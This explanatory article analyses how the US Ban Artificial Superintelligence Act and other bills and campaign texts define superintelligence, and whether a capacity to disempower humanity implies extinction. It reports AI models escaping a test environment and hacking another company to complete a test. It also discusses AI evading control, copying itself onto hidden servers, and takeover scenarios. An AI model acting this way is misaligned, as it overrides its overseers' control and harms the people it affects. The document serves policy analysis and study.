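# Superintelligence defined as the capacity to disempower humanity, and whether that definition implies extinction

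## The definition and the question it raises

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence, which in the loosest sense means AI well beyond human ability. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has rules in place.

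*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one counts. The first, roughly, covers systems that are at least as good as people across a broad range of mental tasks. The second covers AI systems that have "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which the summary says could happen "by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

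Most definitions of superintelligence describe how clever a machine is, but defining it as the capacity to disempower humanity describes what a machine could do to people. Readers are likely to wonder whether such a machine would end humanity. Press accounts blurred the distinction between disempowerment and destruction early. By the time it was introduced, the bill referred to the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shortened this to AI "capable of destroying humanity", omitting disempowerment.

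### What "follows" could mean

Does it follow that a system able to disempower humanity will end humanity? "Follow" has several ordinary meanings, so people who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions.

One claim entails another if the second cannot be false when the first is true. In this strict sense, the definition implies extinction only if everyone's death is part of what it means, so that a system that could disempower humanity but never kills anybody would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. We can settle this by examining the meaning of the words, without evidence about real AI systems.

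People who ask whether the definition implies extinction seldom mean strict logical implication. They usually mean to ask whether everyone would probably die, with a chance above one half, given that such a system exists. Evidence matters a great deal to that question. This conditional probability differs from the chance that AI causes extinction in the next ten years, which also depends on whether anybody builds the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of somebody building it in that time and a 20% chance that everyone dies if they do. Leaving aside any extinction that weaker AI might cause, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A 10% chance of building it, with certain death afterwards, also comes to 10%. Two people can therefore give the same overall figure and disagree about whether a system that meets the definition would probably kill everyone.

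A legislator may not need extinction to be certain, or even more likely than not, to vote for a ban. Building codes require sprinklers in hotels, though very few hotels burn down. The legislator has to judge whether the chance of extinction is high enough, given how much would be lost, to justify a ban despite its drawbacks, including the loss of any good the banned systems might have done. That judgment depends on the probability, but also on values and on what else a government could do instead.

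The three readings are connected in only one direction. If the definition entailed extinction, extinction would be certain once such a system existed, which would settle the argument over probability. If it does not, the probability could be anything from negligible to nearly 1. A probability well under one half might or might not be enough to justify a ban.

### The vocabulary

An AI system is software that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. Most current systems do this using patterns learned from very large amounts of data. An agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving each step. The words "plan and execute" in the summary suggest an agent or a group of agents, since a system that only answers questions would need someone else to carry out the plan.

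The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Journalists usually place superintelligence one step above artificial general intelligence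 (AGI), which is AI that could equal human reasoning.

Good and Bostrom both give performance definitions, which define superintelligence by how well a system does cognitive tasks compared with people. Both men worried about what such a machine might do, and Bostrom spent most of a book on it, but they argued for the danger without making it part of the definition. The disempowerment wording is a capacity definition, based on what a system could do to human power. The two kinds of definition may not cover the same machines. For example, a system could outperform people at nearly every cognitive task but have no means of acting on the world, or it could be extraordinary at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at much else.

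Capacity here means what a system could do under stated conditions if it tried. Propensity is how likely it is to try. A locksmith with her tools can open most of the front doors in town, but that is almost no evidence of whether she burgles houses. The conditions matter too, because without her tools she could open far fewer doors. The passage about disempowerment mentions capabilities but not propensity.

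Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the power to decide its own future. People may survive it, and in some imagined versions they live comfortably. Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99% of the people alive today would not be extinction, because more than 80 million would survive.

A third term, existential catastrophe, overlaps with both and causes a good deal of confusion. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he sorts such catastrophes by the kind of world they leave behind:

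- extinction, where there are no people left;
- unrecoverable collapse, where civilization falls everywhere and the survivors can never rebuild it;
- unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization carries on, but permanently in a terrible form with little or nothing of value in it.

Ord divides the dystopias further into those that nobody wants, those that a small group forces on everyone else, and those that most people want. If people lived through permanent disempowerment by AI, it would fit best among the dystopias, though a mild version might not qualify at all. So every extinction is an existential catastrophe, but someone who warns of an "existential" risk from AI is not necessarily predicting that anyone will die.

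### Why the question came up in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had hacked other organizations. OpenAI's disclosure came first. In July its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to find data that would help them complete the test. In the other cases, someone had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake, as ABC News reported in *'A concern to all'* (2026). Analysts in the article noted that testers had deliberately removed safeguards and that the models were pursuing goals people had set. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, considered the incidents a cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way". Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was more worried because the models had become so powerful while nobody knew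 how to make them safe.

The sponsors gave a simpler account. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said all three companies had acknowledged their AI "escaping human control". That phrase describes OpenAI's case better than the other two. The timing helped the sponsors, because OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

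Company staff then began to talk about extinction in public. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected replies from two of his colleagues in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. This is an overall probability, not one conditional on superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which could include catastrophes that people survive. Critics answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor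 the leading companies. VandeHei and Allen did not accept this, because dozens of employees had told them of the same fears in private, but they conceded that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings.

Others joined in over the next two days, and the terms began to shift. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control, and it can be brief and local or lasting and global. Christiano clearly meant the lasting kind, but the quoted words don't mention extinction, as the headline does. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

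Sanders and Casar took up the warnings at once. On September 9, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Sanders saying that the technology's builders admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". It also quoted Casar, who called the situation an emergency and asked Congress to hold hearings and pass the ban. A week later Sanders brought experts to the Capitol to brief senators. The speakers listed beforehand by Common Dreams included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google so he could warn about the dangers of AI.

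When the bill arrived, several employees of AI companies endorsed it for different reasons. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) carried statements from two of them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". This is a claim about probability, and an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense need not be extinction. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His argument works even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the chance is high enough to act on.

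The bill's prospects were poor. Republicans controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump opposed the bill's aim, though he didn't name the bill. The week it was introduced, shortly before Chinese president Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously, wanted a more measured approach, Roll Call reported.

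It is unclear exactly what the sponsors fear. On September 3 Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", which does not mention deaths. Casar said the same day that it could risk the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans". The subheading of Sanders's *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, refers to AI killing "jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". In a Senate speech on February 25, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sanders said some knowledgeable people fear that superintelligent AI could escape human control and "pose an existential threat to the human race". His next sentence was "In other words, human beings could actually lose control over the planet." These two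 sentences can mean the same thing in Ord's sense of "existential" if the loss of control is permanent and bad enough, but on that reading neither says that everyone dies.

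## How bills and campaign texts define superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence has to specify which systems it covers. The definition matters a lot in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act because the bill treats superintelligence much more harshly than other powerful AI. Stan reported that the bill classes systems as "advanced" if their training took 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. Work on advanced systems would stop at once but could resume when a new department had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell them. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 lists supervising the destruction of any superintelligence among the department's jobs.

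A company can count training operations from its own records. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a count, with the same figure of 10²⁵, to identify general-purpose models that regulators presume to carry "systemic risk". Superintelligence has no such number, so the bill defines it in words. The reported wording changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The September 3 wording is the sponsors' own. The wording of the bill as introduced comes from two press sources, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report based on an advance copy, and Stan's paraphrase.

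- On September 3, a system counted if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.
- On September 23, a system counted if it exceeded human cognitive ability (in most domains or tasks, according to Stan), or if it could plan and execute the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity.

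Each version joins a performance test to a capacity test with the word "or", and the two tests raise quite different problems.

### The performance test

The summary covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities. Without the words about modification, a developer could train a model to refuse certain kinds of work and then argue that the product, as sold, falls short of human performance. Undoing such a restriction can take very little further training, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone with a copy can attempt it. "Easily" still needs a standard, because a modification that takes a large AI company an afternoon may be beyond a university department.

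"Match or exceed" means that a tie is enough. "A broad range" is less than "most" and much less than "all". A system could equal people at law, programming and medical diagnosis, fail at running a shop or calming a frightened child, and arguably still qualify. The summary also doesn't specify which humans it means, which can change the answer. A chess program as strong as a good club player beats nearly everybody but loses to every grandmaster. Good avoided this problem by comparing his machine with the cleverest person there could be, and Bostrom by requiring such a wide margin that the choice of humans hardly matters.

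One objection is that the summary defines human-level AI and calls it superintelligence. A Senate bill uses nearly the same words to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". According to BillTrack50, the bill was referred to the Armed Services Committee on July 31, 2025, and under it a committee would study what AGI could mean for national defense. If anything, the bill's definition sets the higher bar, because "most" covers more than "a broad range".

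OpenAI's Astra gave the objection a concrete example on the day of the announcement. Astra had just come out, and if it was as close to AGI as Brockman suggested, the summary's performance test probably covered it. In a post that Axios quoted the same day, Sanders described something well beyond this, a mind "smarter than any human".

The wording reported on September 23 partly meets the objection. A tie no longer counts, and in Stan's paraphrase a system has to beat people in most domains or tasks. But the wording still doesn't specify by how much, or which people. Suppose testers list 100 kinds of mental work, and a system does 60 of them slightly better than a typical professional and the other 40 badly. It exceeds human performance at most of the tasks, yet it falls far short of what Bostrom had in mind. If the testers compare it with the best specialist in each field, the same system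 may not win at any of them. The count also depends on how testers divide the work. Law could be one domain, or thirty if they split it into tax, contracts, divorce and so on.

A system that matches people at most tasks would also probably soon have a successor that exceeds them, because developers keep improving their systems and human ability is not a natural stopping point. For a company close to the threshold, changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" might postpone the ban by a model generation or two.

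A supporter of the bill could answer that the low bar is deliberate. If the ban applied only once a machine far surpassed everybody, the machine would already exist when the ban took effect, and enforcing the ban could be difficult. This is a reasonable argument for stopping early, but a weaker one for calling the early stage superintelligence, especially in a bill that already has a separate pause for advanced systems. The low bar also has a consequence that the sponsors don't seem to want. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The performance test would not cover an AI that only designs drugs, but a general system that did medical research better than most scientists, and most other mental work better than most people, would be permanently illegal, however safe it was.

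Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) made a related complaint in November that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. "Traits" fits the bill's list of precursors, such as the ability to deceive people, at least as well as it fits the definition of superintelligence. Roll Call reported that the bill bans systems with these precursors, while Stan described one of them, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign. If Roll Call is right, the switch to "exceed" does little to address Reason's complaint, because the ban on precursors could cover existing systems however the bill defined superintelligence.

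### The capacity test

The capacity test concerns what AI could cause, so nobody has to choose a human for comparison. But nearly every word of the September 3 version affects how much it covers.

The performance test refers to "an artificial intelligence system", while the capacity test refers to "AI systems". The plural may be an accident of drafting, but it would matter if a court took it seriously, because a group of systems, or a million copies of one system, can do things that no single copy could. Only the performance test includes the phrase about easy modification. On a strict reading, a model with a flimsy safeguard against hacking might therefore fall outside the capacity test until somebody removed the safeguard. A court could equally decide that the model already has the capability and that the safeguard only blocks its use.

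The phrase "plan and execute" excludes a system that could write a good plan for a coup but couldn't carry it out. A system that acts on somebody else's orders can still meet the definition. If a general used AI to seize power over the whole world, and the AI did all the planning and all the work, it would have the capabilities in the definition even if it stayed under his control. Sanders's post was about AI acting beyond human control, so it doesn't cover this case.

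The summary does not define "disempowerment". It gives only an ambiguous example, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Overthrowing the government could be a step toward disempowering everyone, or it could itself count as disempowering humanity. The second reading sets a much lower threshold, because Americans are about 4% of the world's people and everyone else would still have their own governments. "Undermining" would lower the threshold further, since a well-timed leak of state secrets undermines a government. But hardly anyone would call such a leak "disempowerment of humanity", which counts against the second reading. Neither Cappelletti nor Stan mentions the example in describing the bill as introduced.

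The wording they do report is "destruction or disempowerment", so a system qualifies if it could cause either one, even if it couldn't run the world.

The capacity test remains hard to meet unless the ambiguous example makes it easier. Roll Call reported that, on the day the bill came out, Sanders said he was worried about an AI catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, and about dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system. Neither Chernobyl nor Covid-19, which killed millions of people, took away humanity's power to decide its own future. A system that could cause a disaster of that size, but nothing worse, would not meet the capacity test. The bill would have to deal with it in other ways, such as requiring companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

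### How a system can meet one test and fail the other

Imagine a company rents out an AI office worker that drafts contracts, reads X-rays, writes software and keeps accounts slightly better than a typical professional, and is about as good at most other mental work. It meets both versions of the performance test, at least if typical professionals are the standard. But it fails the capacity test, because no accountant or contract lawyer can disempower humanity, and neither can something slightly better at their jobs. Governments have armies and police, and several billion people would have an interest in stopping it.

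The weakness of this example is that the AI can be copied. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow, and each may work much faster than a person. One such office worker is no threat to any government, but ten million working inside banks, ministries and power companies and coordinating with each other might be. The performance test gives the same result for one copy or ten million because the level of skill is the same. The result of the capacity test may change, especially if "AI systems" covers groups, so a company might meet that test just by buying more computers.

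The opposite case is a specialist. Suppose an army builds a system for cyberwar that finds software flaws faster than any human team, forges convincing messages from anybody, and plans long campaigns that it adjusts as the defenders respond. It can't do most other things, such as teach, diagnose an illness, draft a usable contract or do original science. This system fails the performance test, and Bostrom would not have called it superintelligent. But it passes the capacity test if control over computers and communications is enough to disempower humanity, which depends on how the world works as much as on the system.

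Because the bill joins its two tests with "or", it bans a system that meets either one. In practice, the performance test would probably cover most of the banned systems. The leading companies are building general systems, and a general system seems likely to become somewhat better than professionals at most tasks before it could overpower every government. The capacity test would matter mainly for specialized systems and for very large numbers of copies. A system can therefore be superintelligent in the bill's sense without being able to disempower anybody, so anyone who argues from the bill's definition to human extinction has to start from the capacity test.

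### What other texts measure AI against

Congress already had a stricter definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for advanced AI and would require developers to take part and disclose materials such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the features that mark a system as approaching superintelligence: it can run for a long time without supervision, it is at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, and it may be able to alter itself to get around human control.

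The part about cognition is close to the Sanders-Casar summary and has the same weakness, since matching humans is enough. But the definition also requires autonomy and self-modification, which makes it much narrower. The AI office worker would not meet it unless it could also work unsupervised for long stretches and alter itself. In the Sanders-Casar bill, self-modification is only a precursor.

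The words about human control bring the Hawley-Blumenthal definition a little closer to a capacity test, but evading control is still far short of disempowering humanity. A system that copied itself to a rented server and hid there would have escaped its developers without taking power from anyone else. The bill also seems to distinguish superintelligence from existential threats. In the text on congress.wiki, one of the program's duties is to help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence, exceed human oversight, "or pose existential threats to humanity". There would be less reason to list both if superintelligence meant an existential threat by definition, though this is weak evidence because items in legal lists often overlap. The program would also draw up options for government oversight, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The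 bill went to committee, and Legisletter recorded no floor debate.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. It was drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of an "extinction risk" from superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A capacity test in Clause 3 concerns AI able to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

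These institutions have staff, budgets and known weaknesses, whereas humanity has never fought anyone as a single side. A minister can at least ask the police whether a system could get past them. But "circumvent" is a weak word, because a smuggler who never gets caught circumvents the police without reducing their power over anyone else. And a system that could defeat one country's institutions might still face those of nearly two hundred others. ControlAI campaigns about extinction, but the ability in clause 3 involves no deaths. Perhaps its drafters thought that the defeat of a state would come before extinction and be easier to specify. Sobel's bill is unlikely to pass, because private members' bills get so little time in Parliament that they very rarely become law.

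A separate British proposal, the "kill switch" amendment, concerns a power to switch off AI in an emergency. That power needs a trigger, such as a minister's finding that a system is dangerous, but it can work without a definition of superintelligence.

Campaigners can set a higher bar than legislators for what counts as superintelligence, because nobody has to enforce a public statement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". The institute's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive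 tasks. The AI office worker would fall far short of this. The preamble also mentions disempowerment and extinction, but as possible consequences of superintelligence, not as part of its definition.

Sanders's staff knew of this statement, because a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), dated March 24, 2026, quotes its call for a prohibition. The draft, which proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, also names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, among the statement's supporters. The sponsors' September summary nevertheless sets a much lower threshold for superintelligence than the institute's preamble does.

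The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, published a draft treaty in 2025. The draft defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Bostrom required superintelligence to outperform people by a great margin but didn't say how great. MIRI's draft sets the margin at the point where the system could destroy us. The American bill's capacity test came close to this wording when the word "destruction" was added, although it also covers disempowerment and doesn't require superhuman performance.

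MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins. It presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. The treaty uses its definition of superintelligence to state its purpose, but inspectors would enforce the limit on operations and would not have to work out which machines could destroy humanity.

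Politicians sometimes use the word more loosely than any of these texts. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", Cappelletti reported, and he complained that "artificial" makes it sound fake. That usage would cover all AI, even systems as limited as spam filters.

None of the definitions below requires a system to want power or to be likely to seek it.

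| Text | Test | Measured against | Is autonomy required? | Does intent or extinction appear? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, September 3 summary: performance | Matches or exceeds human cognition across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to | People, unspecified | No | Neither | Summary of a planned bill |
| The same summary: capacity | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Humanity, with the U.S. government as an example | Not expressly, though "execute" suggests it | Neither | Summary of a planned bill |
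| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as the press reported it: performance | Exceeds human cognition in most domains or tasks | People, unspecified | No | Neither | Introduced September 23, 2026 |
| The same bill: capacity | Could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Humanity | Not expressly | No intent; "destruction" comes close to extinction | Introduced September 23, 2026 |
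| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Long autonomous operation, human-level cognition in most domains, and self-modification that could get around control | People and their control over AI | Yes | Neither in the test; existential threats appear among the program's duties | Introduced September 29, 2025; sent to committee |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, clause 3 | Could neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | The state | Not expressly | Neither in this ability | Private member's bill, introduced September 2026 |
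| Future of Life Institute statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Every human | No | Extinction appears as a concern, outside the definition | Public statement, no legal force |
| MIRI draft treaty | Superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Humanity | Not expressly | No intent; destruction is the test | Nonprofit's draft, no legal force |

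### A limit set by a score

All of these definitions require somebody to judge whether a machine fits the wording. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute instead used an existing machine as the yardstick, asking companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", an OpenAI model released that month. The data-center draft from Sanders's office also quotes this letter. The GPT-4 yardstick avoids any comparison with people, but it still requires judgment because "powerful" doesn't refer to a specific quantity.

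On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). As a measure, they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The idea came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

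To measure perplexity, a tester feeds a passage to the model one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. Before each piece the model assigns a probability to everything that might come next, and the tester records the probability it gave to the piece that actually came. For N pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/N).

Suppose the model gave the three pieces of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The inverses are 2, 4 and 8. Their product is 64, and the cube root of 64 gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely continuations. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every piece with certainty would score 1.

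Perplexity is easy to measure, and lower perplexity tends to go with greater general ability, because predicting text well takes knowledge of grammar, facts and often the subject under discussion. Much of the evidence that perplexity improves predictably comes from Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), on which he was lead author, found that models' prediction error, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data and computing power.

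Kaplan replied to the proposal on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer gives it tasks and rewards it for completing them. This can make the model much better at programming or working through a long plan without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A company that had reached an agreed limit on perplexity could keep improving its model this way, and would have a strong incentive to. This is a serious flaw for the capacity test, because skill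 at carrying out long plans is central to what "plan and execute" means, and that skill could keep growing without any change in the perplexity score.

Under a limit on ability, a company could gain by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. Suppose a model scores 4 on a text cut into 200 pieces. If the tester joins the pieces into 100 pairs, the same predictions give a score of 4 × 4, or 16, per pair, which makes the model look much weaker. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the unit, for example by scoring every model per letter. It would be harder to catch a company that trained its model to predict ordinary prose slightly badly.

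In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues found that human volunteers were worse at the task than even fairly small models of the time. Models had therefore passed human level on this measure years before anyone seriously suggested that they were superintelligent. Any useful limit would have to be well beyond human performance, and nobody has shown which score corresponds to the ability to disempower humanity.

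OpenAI proposes an agreement among companies, which would have no legal force. Casar had already rejected that approach in September, telling reporters that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Congress could instead write a perplexity limit into a statute, much as the Sanders-Casar bill uses a count of training operations. It would then have to choose the number, the text on which perplexity is measured and the unit, and revise them whenever developers found a way to make models more capable without lowering the score.

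## What follows from the definition by logic alone

The capacity test in the bill as introduced covers AI that could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. One coherent scenario in which such a system exists and people survive, even a very unlikely one, is enough to show that this wording doesn't entail extinction.

The definition doesn't logically imply extinction, for two reasons. First, "could" refers to a capacity, which may never be used. American and Russian leaders have been able to kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and so far they haven't. Second, "or" means that a system can qualify because it could disempower humanity, even if it couldn't cause extinction.

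### Meeting the test without killing everyone

Suppose a company builds a system that could overpower every government, but trains it so well that it only does the laboratory work its operators request. The system meets the definition for as long as it runs, and nobody comes to harm.

Or suppose the system does try, and starts copying itself into military networks, but an engineer notices and governments cut the power to its data centers in time. Whether this system ever met the test depends on how strictly we read "sufficient capabilities". On a strict reading, capabilities are sufficient only if an attempt would succeed, so the failure proves that the system did not qualify when it tried. People usually speak more loosely, and say that a professional footballer can score from the penalty spot even though she sometimes misses. Even on the strict reading, a system that once qualified may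 later fail, because what it can do depends on the defenses it faces. It might have been able to beat the world's defenses in March but fail in June, after governments have repaired the flaws it needed.

A successful takeover need not kill everyone either. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, granted that a superintelligence might act on its own, have goals incompatible with ours and see people as a threat, but still asked why extermination would follow. It could deter us, manipulate us, make itself indispensable or get its resources elsewhere in the solar system. Humanity could lose the power to decide its future while all eight billion of us stay alive. For example, machines could control the armies, banks and power stations while people raise children, eat well and vote in elections that change nothing.

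In the last case, the general uses AI to seize power over the whole world. His system has the capacity to disempower humanity and has used it, but humanity is not extinct as long as he is alive.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drops the "or" and requires that a system be able to destroy humanity. That still describes what a system could do, so it doesn't entail extinction either. To entail extinction, a definition would have to include the outcome, as in "AI that will kill everyone", and no inspector could apply that definition with certainty until it was too late.

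These stories refute only the claim that extinction is certain. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that a highly intelligent machine could be hostile to the much stronger claim that it is likely to be. Critics of the extinction argument can make the same mistake in reverse by treating the possibility that a superintelligence could leave us alive as evidence that it would.

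### Extinction by AI that falls outside the definition

The implication fails in the other direction too, because AI could help cause extinction without meeting the definition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the danger of AI with its own goals from the danger of accidents and misuse. One example of misuse is AI that helps people create new and highly lethal pathogens. Suppose a small group uses a program that can only design viruses to make a disease that kills everyone. The program is much worse than people at most mental work, so it fails the performance test. It also fails the capacity test, because the group planned and carried out the attack.

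Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort such disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and tell a story for each case: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to answer border violations automatically. Each response crosses another country's red line and triggers a larger response, and leaders who want to back down look weak. The machines keep fighting as the populations behind them die. This war starts from rules that people wrote, and it doesn't require a machine that could plan humanity's defeat.

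Critch and Tsimerman count the death of "all or almost all" people as omnicide, and the drone war in their story kills almost all, which falls short of extinction. But the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone would survive such a war. Even a perfectly enforced ban on systems able to disempower humanity would therefore leave some chance of extinction through AI, unless other parts of the law dealt with weaker systems.

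### Three steps from capacity to extinction

To get from capacity to extinction by takeover, an argument has to add three claims: that a system with the capacity tries to take power, that it succeeds, and that everyone dies as a result. If these were the only way for people to die out, the probability would be

P(extinction | capacity) = P(attempt | capacity) × P(success | attempt) × P(everyone dies | success).

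The vertical bar means "given". "Capacity" means that at least one system meets the capacity test, "attempt" covers a system acting on its own or on somebody's orders, and "success" means that humanity is disempowered. Each factor is conditional on all the earlier events, so the last factor is the chance that everyone dies given that a capable system exists, has tried to disempower humanity and has succeeded.

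Multiplying the factors is valid even though the steps affect one another. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out about a similar calculation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the multiplication rule doesn't require independence, only that each probability be conditional on the earlier steps. A system that plans well would probably wait until it expected to win, so the attempts that do occur may succeed much more often than attempts made at random would. The middle factor must therefore be the chance of success given that an attempt occurs, not the chance that a typical system would succeed at a typical time.

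The first factor also depends on how many systems there are and how long they run. If a hundred systems each had an independent 1% chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%. Copies of a single model are not independent, since they share whatever flaw would lead one of them to try. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers failures over thousands of years in a reply to critics, and over that long even a tiny yearly chance adds up. Someone who considers only the next decade could accept all the paper's reasoning and still reach a far lower probability.

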